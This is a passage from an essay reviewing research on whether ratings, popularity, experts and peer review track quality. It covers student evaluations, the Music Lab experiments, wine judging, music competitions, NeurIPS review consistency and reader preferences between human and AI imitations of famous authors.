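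Even the positive half of the result may not hold elsewhere. Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez (2017) combined studies of courses with several sections and a common exam, in a paper whose title ends *Student Evaluation of Teaching Ratings and Student Learning Are Not Related*. An influential 1981 review by Peter Cohen had put the correlation between evaluations and learning at 0.43. Uttl and his colleagues argued that this came largely from small studies, some with only a handful of sections, where large correlations easily arise by chance and are more likely to be published. After allowing for that, they found that evaluations explained at most about 1% of the differences in learning. A common exam is an imperfect measure, as the Air Force results show, so this can't rule out that students notice something valuable that exams miss, but anyone who wants to use evaluations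 to measure learning now needs to provide evidence that they do.

### When learning feels like failing

Louis Deslauriers, who teaches physics at Harvard, had noticed that students often preferred what he called "smooth-as-silk traditional lectures" (quoted in the Harvard Gazette). He and his colleagues wondered whether students felt they learned more from these lectures.

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared lectures with active learning in a large introductory physics course. One group heard a polished lecture in which an experienced instructor worked through the problems. The other group had the same material but tried the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups swapped for a second topic. After each class, the students took a test and rated how much they felt they had learned.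 They scored about half a standard deviation higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower.

ANU's *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning* gives the researchers' three explanations: lectures flow nicely while active classes are messy, beginners are poor judges of their own learning, and students may not realise that struggling is part of learning. The first explanation concerns *fluency*, how easily a person takes something in. People tend to treat ease as a sign that a thing is true, good or well understood. In a 1999 experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people were more likely to believe simple statements about which country a town is in when the colour of the print made the statements easy to read.

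A 2013 experiment by Shana Carpenter and her colleagues isolated fluency better than the comparison of Harvard classes, which differed in many other ways. Students watched a short video of an instructor explaining a genetics concept. In one version she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke without hesitating. In the other she delivered the same script hunched over her notes, with awkward pauses. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember much more than the other group expected to, but both groups remembered about the same amount.

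Fluency is a reasonable cue, because a person usually does find a subject easier after learning it, and a confused lecture is often a bad one. The cue fails when the ease comes from someone else's skill. A student who watches a professor solve a problem can mistake the professor's competence for his own until the exam. Bjork and Yan (2016) point out why this matters: students decide what to study next using their sense of what they know, which is often inaccurate.

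Results from other classrooms are mixed. In a survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes that relied on lectures. This agrees with the Harvard finding but shows only an association. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to a hands-on statistics workshop or a conventional one. Among the 39 students who answered their questionnaire, those in the hands-on workshop knew more and felt more confident, but they weren't more satisfied with the workshop.

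Unlike the Harvard students, medical students in the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt that they learned more in the active sessions, and they preferred them on all four questions. The researchers suggest that people who have already finished a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning, though the subject matter could also explain the result. If experience is the reason, this supports Hume's view that judges improve with practice, and the Harvard result applies to beginners in a hard subject and shouldn't be generalised to all students.

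In *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, Deslauriers and McCarty compare the choice between learning and feeling that one has learned to a visit to the doctor, where a patient wants to be cured and not just to feel cured. A doctor who provided only the feeling would be like Plato's cook, who flatters, although nobody in the Harvard study was flattering the students.

### Answering an easier question

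In 2002, Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described such errors as *attribute substitution*, in which people faced with a hard question often answer a related easier one without noticing. Students who find it hard to tell how much they learned may instead judge how clear the teaching was. Parents can hardly judge how well a car seat would protect a child in a crash, so they may judge whether it feels solid. A rater comparing two chatbot answers could make the same kind of substitution.

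Besides fluency, another source of easy answers is a person's general opinion of the thing. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that when army officers rated their men on intelligence, physique, leadership and character, the ratings agreed with one another far too closely. Officers gave high marks for everything to the men they thought well of. Thorndike called this a halo, and psychologists now call it the *halo effect*.

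Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that liking a teacher can affect how students rate his other qualities. They filmed two interviews with the same man, who spoke English with a European accent, and had him act warmly towards his students in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version mostly found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version mostly found them irritating. The students denied that liking or disliking him had influenced these ratings. Some who had seen the cold version thought instead that his accent had made them dislike him.

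Detailed rating forms are less informative than they look when people answer every question from one overall impression, which is known as the halo effect. Carrell and West found that higher ratings on each of the six evaluation questions they examined went with worse results in later courses. If students answered all six from their overall impression of the professor, those findings are closer to one piece of evidence than six. IESE Business School describes research in which detailed questions also affected the overall rating. Scoring separate aspects of a service pushed it up or down, whether or not those aspects had mattered to the customer, so a website that adds a question about parking may change its hotels' overall ratings.

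In *Sight over Sound in the Judgment of Music Performance* (2013), Chia-Jung Tsay asked people to pick the winners of international classical music competitions from clips, a few seconds long, of the three finalists. Tsay reported that people who heard only the sound did no better than guessing, which would succeed a third of the time, while people who watched silent video were right about half the time. Professional musicians showed the same pattern. Most participants had expected the sound to be the best guide.

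Tsay's clips are good evidence that visible behaviour predicts who wins, but they don't show that the judges mistook looking passionate for playing well, or that the wrong people won. Tsay used the judges' own decision as the standard, which is another rating, so nothing in the experiment measures who played best. The three finalists had survived earlier rounds and may have sounded almost equally good, in which case even a slight influence of appearance could decide the result. A few seconds may also be enough to see how a pianist moves but far too short to hear how she shapes a sonata. Samuel Mehr, Daniel Scannell and Ellen Winner repeated the effect in 2018 but called it one of "limited interpretability".

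### When ratings do well

Ratings can only help if buyers agree to some extent on what is good. *Beyond the Stars* (2025), a working paper in economics, models shoppers who see the average rating and number of reviews for two products and can buy either one or neither. Where one product is better for everybody, ratings steer people towards it and discourage them from buying at all when quality is low. Where two equally large groups want opposite things, the average doesn't make shoppers better off overall. If half the buyers of a hot sauce love its strength and the other half can't swallow it, a three-star average doesn't reflect either group's experience.

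This fits poorly with the product tests. De Langhe and his colleagues deliberately chose categories in which some products are better for nearly everyone. Under the model, ratings should be most informative in those categories, yet the researchers found that stars were a weak guide to quality there. For ratings to track quality, raters must be able to detect it as well as agree on what it is.

Ratings track merit better under some conditions. Large differences in stars are more informative than small ones, as the 65% figure for a gap of more than one star suggests. In Germany, stars were a better guide to new products than to old ones. In the American data, they were also more accurate when many people had rated a product, but Köcher found no such improvement. More ratings from parents who haven't had a crash add no information about crash protection.

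Users should be best at judging qualities they experience directly and soon, such as whether headphones hurt after an hour or whether a kettle leaks. An average rating can hide even these. Zeng advises shoppers to read the reviews and look for recurring complaints, because the text contains much more information than the number. A buyer's report that the handle snapped in the third week is useful to other shoppers, even if he gave the kettle four stars because he liked the colour.

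## How much does popularity say about quality?

Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies. They may have missed something that readers recognised, or the book may have had a lucky start and then sold because other people were buying it. The sales figures fit both explanations. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, imagine settling the question by rerunning history several times from the day the book came out and seeing whether it becomes a hit each time.

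Nobody can do this for Harry Potter, but the two sociologists had already done it for some songs.

### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe Music Lab, a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers recruited 14,341 participants, most of them under 25, mainly through an American site for teenagers. Participants saw a list of bands and song titles and chose which songs to play. They rated each song they played from one star ("I hate it") to five ("I love it"), and could then download it.

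The songs had to be unfamiliar so that participants wouldn't already have opinions about them. The researchers took a random sample of bands from a music-hosting site and dropped any that toured widely. They showed the final list to a student radio DJ and a website's music editor, and neither recognised any of the bands. They also asked participants whether they had heard of an invented band, Peter on Fire. About 14% said they had, roughly the same share as for the real bands.

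A fifth of the participants chose songs without any information about what others had done, much as public leaderboards of AI models hide the models' names until after a vote. The researchers split everyone else at random among eight separate "worlds". In each world, a number beside every song, starting at zero, showed how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded it. Since the worlds had the same songs and similar participants, a song could do much better in one world than in another only through chance and the influence of participants on each other.

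Each of the two experiments had about 7,000 participants. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with download counts beside them. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. In experiment 1, people who could see the counts had about a 20% chance of playing the song that was then most popular. In experiment 2, the chance was almost 50%, compared with about 5% for a song in the middle of the list.

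Salganik and his colleagues tested whether seeing other people's choices made success more unequal and harder to predict. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is based on the average difference in download share between every pair of songs, and runs from 0, where all songs do equally well, to 1, where one song gets every download. In experiment 1, it was 0.24 when people chose independently and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds where people could see others' choices. In experiment 2, it was 0.19 when people chose independently and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the worlds. The difference between the two experiments' worlds is about as large as the difference in income inequality between France and Nigeria.

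They measured unpredictability by comparing each song's share of downloads across worlds. If a song got 2% of the downloads in one world and 6% in another, the gap was four percentage points. They averaged these gaps over all pairs of worlds and all songs. Some variation would occur by luck even if nobody influenced anybody, so they also split the independent group in half at random, 1,000 times, and measured the gaps between the halves. The gaps between worlds were reliably larger than the gaps between halves. The gaps between worlds were also about 50% larger in experiment 2 than in experiment 1, though the evidence for that increase falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

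The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro. It ranked 26th of the 48 among people choosing independently, but first in one world and 40th in another.

### What the best songs were best at

The "best" songs in these results are the ones with the largest share of downloads among people choosing independently, because the researchers had no measure of how good the songs were as music. The 2006 paper calls this share quality. By 2009 Salganik and Watts preferred to call it "appeal", and warned that it isn't necessarily the same as quality. Participants chose what to play from the names alone, so a dull song with a catchy title could have ranked as the best of the 48.

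Music Lab can separate a song's appeal from the effect of other people's choices, but it doesn't measure merit. A chart position reflects appeal imperfectly, and the experiment can't show how much appeal reflects merit.

Appeal also depends on the audience. Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with 2,930 people who were older, more often male and more international. The songs' appeal to these people had a correlation of only 0.37 with their appeal to the participants in experiment 2. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of experiment 2, but with the older audience it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other.

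Salganik and Watts estimated how well a record company could predict hits if it knew exactly what its audience would choose independently. Compared with guessing that every song would get an equal share, this knowledge reduced the error by only 16% in experiment 2 and by 38% in experiment 3, where people listened to about twice as many songs. Knowing how the songs had done in a world with the other audience was almost useless, reducing the error by 2% in one direction and increasing it by 3% in the other. The researchers call these figures only suggestive, but they make it easier to see how eight publishers could all be wrong about a book without being bad judges.

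Music Lab only roughly imitated a real market. According to the supplement to the 2006 paper by Salganik and colleagues, the median participant played one song and downloaded none. Music Lab had no radio or advertising, and participants could not talk to each other. The researchers expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which seems likely. But people in real markets also have months to hear a song again, tire of it, or find a better one.

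### Can a false hit stay on top?

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested what happens when popularity information is false. They let people use the site normally for a while, then inverted the ranking in two worlds. The most downloaded song swapped places and download counts with the least downloaded, the second with the 47th, and so on. The experiment had 12,207 participants, and those who arrived after the switch had no way of knowing about it.

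For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. Songs that falsely appeared popular gained downloads, and songs that falsely appeared unpopular lost them. But the songs with the most appeal recovered over time. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because they kept following the list to songs they didn't like.

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt thinks this recovery is normal. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), he argues that a false lead lasts only if the share of new choosers who pick the leading option is at least as large as its existing share. Suppose that 15% of people would choose song A over song B if they didn't know what others had chosen. By luck, 95% of the first group choose A. The next group gives equal weight to its own taste and the first group's choices, so 55% of them choose A. If the two groups are the same size,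 A's overall share is now 75%. If a third group gives equal weight to its own taste and that overall share, only 45% of them choose A. A's lead keeps shrinking even though each later group partly follows the crowd.

He then reanalysed the Music Lab data. In the two upside-down worlds, he compared the song that had been top before the switch with the one that had been bottom. Among the later half of the participants, the former top song led by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and by 75 to 74 in the other, even though it had started from the bottom of the screen. In the 2006 experiments, he split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent ranking. The match improved in 15 of the 16 worlds. In experiment 1 the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, about as high as independent choices would have given. In experiment 2 it rose from 0.57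 to 0.66, short of the 0.75 that independent choices would have given.

Because those experiments ended before the rankings had settled, van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 people. They chose between two options on seven questions about subjects including wallpaper, modern art and music. He gave the less appealing option a fictitious lead of about 93%, but the more appealing option ended up ahead in all seven cases.

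Both sides can be right, because they measured different things. Salganik and his colleagues measured the size of a song's success, while van de Rijt mostly measured the songs' final order. He accepts that social influence exaggerates differences, so a song with slightly more appeal can end up with several times the downloads. A bestseller list may be a fair guide to which books people like more but a very poor guide to how much more they like them. Even the order can be wrong for a long time, which matters because many songs and books have only a few weeks to find an audience.

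Van de Rijt also found that a less appealing option can keep its lead when people's choices are limited. Some participants could see only the options that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked, so they had no choice if those two had picked the same thing. Under this rule, the less appealing option stayed ahead in two of the seven cases. Bookshops, radio stations and school syllabuses limit choice in a similar way because they mostly offer what is already well known, and people who never come across a better book can't help correct the ranking.

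When popularity does correct itself, it returns to what people would have chosen independently. That may be good enough for a song. But if most parents choosing independently would buy the less safe of two car seats, a self-correcting market would make that seat the more popular one and restore its lead whenever chance disturbed it.

### Does fame make people like things?

On the evidence so far, other people's choices might have changed only what participants played, not what they thought of it. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reached this conclusion from the Music Lab data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*. In their model, download counts influenced which songs people tried, but made no material difference to whether they downloaded a song once they were listening to it.

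*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review article, describes an experiment in which Lev Muchnik and his colleagues took more than 100,000 comments on a website and gave some of them a false first vote. Comments given a positive first vote were more likely to receive further positive votes. A negative first vote attracted more negative votes but also more positive ones, and the two roughly cancelled out. The researchers' explanation is that any early vote brings in more voters, and that voters generally prefer to be positive. If so, the false votes may have affected who voted more than they affected what people thought of the comments.

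Fame could still change people's tastes more slowly, through repetition. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people come to like things merely because they have encountered them before, which is called the *mere exposure effect*. It occurs with nonsense words, unfamiliar characters and irregular shapes, even when people don't remember having seen them. If it also occurs with art, Hume's test of time is a weaker guide to merit than he supposed.

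In 2003, James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, looked for the effect in Impressionist paintings. He used 66 pairs of similar works, each pair by the same artist. To estimate how often people might have seen each picture, he and an assistant searched Cornell's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions in 980 books. Some paintings appeared only twice, while Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times. Cutting then showed the pairs to 166 students and asked which picture in each they liked better. They tended to prefer the one reproduced more often, though they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures.

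This could mean that editors choose the better paintings. Cutting had some evidence against that. Young children, who haven't spent years around Impressionist posters and calendars, didn't prefer the pictures that books reproduced more often. But Hume thought taste requires practice, so he wouldn't have expected young children to prefer the better paintings.

Cutting's classroom experiment is more convincing because he controlled the exposure himself. During a lecture course, he showed students paintings for a couple of seconds at a time, without comment, and showed the less reproduced ones about four times as often as the others. By the end, these students no longer preferred the paintings reproduced more often in books. The paintings had not changed, so repetition must have added to their appeal. Cutting assumed that the famous paintings deserve their place, but he thought that many neglected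 ones deserve it equally and that exposure helps the famous ones stay famous.

Aaron Meskin and his colleagues at the University of Leeds noticed that all of Cutting's paintings were good, according to the university's press release *Does increased exposure to a piece* (2013). If repetition alone creates liking, it should work for bad paintings too, but if repetition helps people see what is in a picture, it might make them like a bad one less. The Leeds researchers therefore repeated the basic design with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, whose cottages most critics despise, and John Everett Millais, a Victorian painter whom they respect.

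Students who saw the Kinkades more often liked them less. Published accounts disagree about whether extra exposure made students like Millais more or made no difference. If they liked Millais more, exposure raised liking for good paintings and lowered it for bad ones, as Hume would predict. If it made no difference, the study failed to reproduce Cutting's effect even for a good painter, and the two results are harder to reconcile.

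Familiarity alone doesn't easily explain the Kinkade result, but comparing only two artists can't show that merit made the difference. Students may have grown bored with Kinkade's pictures because they are brighter than Millais's and more like one another. Repetition generally increases liking more for complex things than for simple ones. People who listen attentively to music also tend to like a piece more over the first few hearings and less after many, so liking for a simple picture might peak sooner. To separate merit from simplicity and sameness, researchers would need many artists of each kind, including some whose work is simple and admired and others whose work is elaborate and bad.

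These experiments weaken the argument from lasting fame but don't refute it. Exposure can add to a good painting's appeal, so a famous painting probably owes some of its appeal to its fame. But the Kinkades show that seeing a painting more often doesn't always make people like it more.

### What a prize does to a book's ratings

A literary prize makes a book better known without changing its text. In 2014 Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey published a study of 64 English-language books that had won or been finalists for major prizes between 2007 and 2011. Using thousands of reviews from Goodreads, a website where readers rate books, they compared the winners with the finalists that had lost.

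After the announcement, the winners gained more readers, but their ratings fell more than those of the losing finalists. If prestige or familiarity simply made people like a book more, we would expect the opposite. Comparing the winners with the other finalists matters because ratings often drift downwards as a book ages, and a prize jury had thought well of all these books.

Kovács and Sharkey's main explanation is that the prize changed who was reading. Before a slow, melancholy novel wins a prize, most of the people who pick it up like that kind of book. Afterwards it also attracts people who read one prizewinner a year or received it as a gift, and more of them dislike slow, melancholy novels. They also found signs of a smaller group of readers who were put off by the popularity itself.

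Readers who review a novel before it wins a prize are unusually sympathetic, so the fall in its ratings afterwards doesn't mean that the earlier ratings were more accurate. An obscure novel with 4.2 stars may be no better than a prizewinner with 3.8, because most of the obscure novel's readers chose it expecting to like it.

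## Do experts judge better than the public?

The members of a prize jury have usually read far more novels than the people who later give the winner three stars. Hume would have trusted the jury, provided that its members were true judges. Whether real experts deserve that trust depends on whether they give the same verdict on the same thing twice, whether they agree with each other, and whether their verdicts respond to anything in the work itself. People tend to confuse these criteria, but experts can meet one without meeting the others. A critic who gave every red wine a gold medal would be consistent but unhelpful, and a panel might agree only because its members had all read the same label.

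### The same wine three times

Wine is convenient for testing consistency because a judge can taste the same thing twice without knowing it. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested 65 to 70 judges a year this way from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four experts tasted 30 wines, including repeated samples poured from one bottle. About one judge in ten kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group, and another one in ten sometimes gave it both a bronze and a gold. The judges were more consistent about what they disliked than about what they liked.

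Some scores will match by luck, so researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called *kappa*:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much judges agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people who toss coins will match half the time, so if two judges choosing between two options match 70% of the time, their kappa is 0.4. Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, used a version that treats a near miss as less serious than a large gap. He suggested that an expert wine judge should reach 0.7, but fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies did.

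Hodgson suggested the 0.7 threshold himself, and a lower one would admit more judges. He didn't test ordinary drinkers on the same task, so his results can't show that experts are no better than the public. Tasting thirty wines in one sitting would tire anyone's palate, but competitions work that way, and shoppers see the resulting medals.

Different competitions also give the same wine different results. *Are wine competitions reliable?* (Goode, 2009) reports an analysis of 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those gold-medal wines won no award in another competition. A wine with a 12% chance of gold at each of five competitions would win at least one gold 47% of the time, so a gold sticker may mostly show that the winery entered the wine in many competitions.

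### Does expensive wine taste better?

If judges are inconsistent but not biased, their errors should cancel out over enough tastings. A large group could then detect a difference that no single judge reliably tastes. For *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (2008), Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues collected 6,175 ratings from 506 people at 17 tastings. The 523 wines cost between $1.65 and $150 a bottle, and neither the taster nor the person pouring knew which wine was which. Tasters rated each wine bad, okay, good or great. About 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course.

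The untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less. On a 100-point scale, they would rate a wine that cost ten times as much about four points lower, while trained tasters would rate it about seven points higher. The second figure is uncertain, because the trained tasters' preference for expensive wine was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. Price and training together accounted for only about half of 1% of the variation in ratings.

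This doesn't show that trained tasters can detect quality and others can't, because a higher price doesn't necessarily mean a better wine. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study in which the critic Robert Parker's ratings raised the prices of Bordeaux wines. If people on wine courses learn to value what critics value, and critics' praise makes wines expensive, trained tasters would prefer expensive wines whether or not those wines were better. The tastings do show that an ordinary drinker shouldn't expect to enjoy a wine more because it costs more.

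Goldstein and colleagues also describe experiments by Roman Weil testing whether people can taste the difference at all. Weil gave people three glasses, two of which held the same wine, and asked them to find the odd one out. A guess would be right a third of the time. When one wine came from a vintage that Parker had praised and the other from one he had panned, 41% of people were right. When one was a producer's reserve bottling and the other the regular one, 40% were. Those who were right were about as likely to prefer the supposedly worse wine as the better one.

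That last result is weak evidence. If a third of guessers pick correctly by chance, a success rate of 41% means that only about 12% of the tasters could tell the vintages apart. Roughly seven in ten of those who answered correctly were lucky guessers, whose preferences would split evenly anyway. The few who could taste the difference might have strongly preferred the better vintage, and the overall figures would barely show it.

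### A lottery for pianists

The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Belgium, one of the most prestigious in classical music, assigns its pianists their playing order at random. Ginsburgh and van Ours used this random order to study eleven consecutive competitions in *Expert opinion and compensation* (2002; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2003). Playing order was correlated with the results even though it has nothing to do with how good a pianist is, so the verdict depended partly on when a pianist played. *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (2001), an analysis of the piano and violin contests between 1956 and 1999, also reports strong evidence of bias in the rankings.

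Ginsburgh and van Ours asked whether pianists who score well go on to greater success because the jury spotted the best pianists or because its verdict made their careers. Ordinarily nobody can separate these explanations, because good pianists tend to get both good scores and good careers. But the lottery for performance slots affected scores without changing talent. Pianists who drew favourable slots did better afterwards than those who drew bad ones, which talent alone can't explain. An earlier version of the work, *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001), concludes that high scores themselves affect later success.

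This removes an obvious way to check experts' judgement. A jury can't cite its winners' fame as proof that it chose well if its verdict helped make them famous. Hume's test of time has the same problem whenever critics decide which works keep getting attention.

The lottery does not show how the slot affects the score. Jurors might mark too cautiously early on. But a pianist might also play worse in an unfavourable slot, in which case the jury could be accurately scoring what it heard. Either way, the ranking is an imperfect guide to who is the better pianist.

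Some competitions also let the audience award a prize. In a study of 370 competitions in 22 countries between 1979 and 2021, described by WU Vienna, the jury and the audience chose the same performer only 38% of the time. Random picks would match 17% of the time with six finalists and 33% with three, so how far 38% exceeds chance depends on the number of finalists. Juries were less favourable to women and to performers from the host country. That could be prejudice or unmeasured differences between the finalists, but the researchers found no such pattern in the audience prizes. They also found that winning an audience prize predicted winning later competitions, while being the jury's first choice didn't.

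This last finding is awkward for the experts, because later competitions have juries too. It is also in some tension with the Belgian result, although a career and a medal at the next contest are different kinds of success. Neither study can show whether juries or audiences judged the playing more accurately, because there is no independent measure of who played best. But the audience's record is good enough that we can't assume the jury judged better just because its members were trained.

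### Two committees for one paper

Scientists judge each other's work by peer review, in which a few specialists read a paper and advise whether to publish it. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how much the outcome depends on who those specialists are. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits that experiment. New organisers repeated it in 2021, on a larger scale and without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

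| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | about half | 50.6% |

About half the accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had rerun the process. Because the conference accepts fewer than one paper in four, committees that decided at random in 2021 would have rejected 77% of each other's choices. The real committees rejected about a third fewer than that.

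The 2021 committees also did about a third better than chance on the papers they rejected. Of the papers one committee rejected, the other accepted 14.9%, whereas random committees with the same acceptance rate would have accepted 22.7%. The low figure can make reviewers seem much better at recognising bad papers than good ones, but it describes the same disagreements as the figure for accepted papers and is lower only because most papers are rejected.

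The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special attention, and the other recommended 25. Three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, since the choices also depended on how broad an audience a paper would interest. Many of the disagreements over acceptance were about borderline papers. Disagreement falls from 23% to 16% if a committee's "accept, but could go down" counts as agreeing with a rejection, and a rejection that could go up counts as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance.

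Cortes and Lawrence estimated where the 2014 disagreements came from. Their model treats a reviewer's score as the sum of three things:

score = what all reviewers see in the paper + how generous this reviewer is in general + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper

In the model, the shared part of the scores has a variance of 1.28, generosity 0.24 and personal opinion 1.27. Once the organisers correct for generosity, about half the remaining variation comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part objective quality, but it would also include any prejudice that every reviewer held.

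Their estimate may overstate how much reviewers agree. It implies that two individual reviewers' scores should have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. Each committee averaged the scores of at least three reviewers, which should cancel some of the personal opinion and raise the correlation between committees to at least 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers of the same paper discuss it and may persuade each other of a view that the other committee never forms. The model would include that shared view in its estimate of the paper's quality.

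Reviewing at other conferences may be about as noisy as at NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses ordinary review records to estimate the noise in nine years of reviewing at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. In its simulation of ICLR 2021, with three reviewers per paper, committees disagreed about as much as they did in the NeurIPS experiment.

More agreement wouldn't necessarily be an improvement. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. To see whether the reviewers had noticed anything important, they counted each paper's later citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of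 the accepted ones.

They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. This is better evidence than the acceptance figures, but two things weaken it. First, accepted papers mostly have high scores, and this narrow range makes any correlation between scores and citations smaller. Second, citations are also a form of popularity. Researchers cite what their colleagues are already citing, much as Music Lab's visitors played what others had downloaded, and a rigorous paper on an unfashionable question may get few citations.

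Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts more citations. If so, even specialists' confidence depends partly on fluency, as it did for the Harvard physics students. Clarity is a merit in a paper, but a separate one from correctness.

In a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, people who had written several papers together disagreed about which of two of their joint papers was better roughly a third of the time, even though authors know their own papers best. Beygelzimer and colleagues think this may reflect a basic difficulty in measuring the merit of research, not just careless reviewing.

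### Fifty authors, 28 writers and three AI models

Experts and the public can judge the same pieces of prose, which AI models can now write. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 celebrated authors, from Virginia Woolf to Han Kang. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion report, adds the readers' reasons for their judgements and some interviews.

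The 28 human writers came mostly from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. For each author, three of them each wrote a passage of up to 450 words, using 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a summary of what should happen in the passage. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote passages from the same material. This gave 150 pairs, each with one human passage and one AI passage.

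For the second part, the researchers trained (*fine-tuned*) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, except the passages that the human writers were imitating. Each copy produced one passage, which the researchers paired with all three human imitations of that author.

The same 28 writers then judged pairs of passages, though never their own work. So did 516 general readers, all college graduates from Britain or the United States, recruited online. Neither group knew who or what had written a passage. In one task, they chose the better-written passage. In the other, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that better captured its style.

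The researchers report the results as *odds ratios*. Suppose readers choose the AI passage 60 times in 100. The odds of choosing it are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, which is 2.25. A value of 1 means no preference, and a value below 1 means readers preferred the human passage. Odds ratios make preferences look larger than percentages do, so the table gives both.

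| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, AI with instructions only | 0.13 (27% chose AI) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Quality, AI after fine-tuning | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Style, AI with instructions only | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Style, AI after fine-tuning | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Chakrabarty and Dhillon give a higher figure, 82.7%, for how often the trained readers preferred the human writing in their first verdict. The two researchers probably counted each pair once, by the majority verdict of its three trained readers. Their report also includes only 131 general readers, compared with 516 in the fuller one.

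With instructions alone, the two groups chose opposite winners. Training a model on the general readers' choices would have rewarded prose that most trained writers thought was worse.

The general readers shared a weak preference for the AI passages, but individual choices varied a great deal. Their agreement on quality was very low, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 among trained readers. Even so, their choices leaned towards AI by more than chance can explain, and the researchers had excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write the explanation that each choice required.

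Kappa can't show whether that variation is carelessness or a real difference in taste. To find out, the researchers would have had to show people the same pair more than once, as Hodgson did with wines and judges. Someone with unusual tastes would make the same choice again, while someone choosing carelessly often wouldn't.

Averaging readers' judgements can remove the effect of carelessness, but not a difference in what readers want. About 19 general readers saw each of these pairs. By the reasoning that applies to the NeurIPS committees, their pooled verdict should be nearly as repeatable as that of three trained readers, but it would still favour the AI.

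The trained readers might also have marked passages down because signs such as stock phrases suggested that AI wrote them. Some evidence supports this. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the passages that the models wrote from instructions alone, and the higher its AI score for a passage, the less the trained readers liked it. This link was much weaker among general readers. The features the researchers had measured, including how many clichés a passage contained, accounted for only about a quarter of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained readers' choices.

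However, a cliché is a fault in prose whoever writes it, so a reader who dislikes one isn't necessarily prejudiced against machines. To separate dislike of clichés from prejudice, the researchers could have added the same clichés to human passages and removed them from AI ones.

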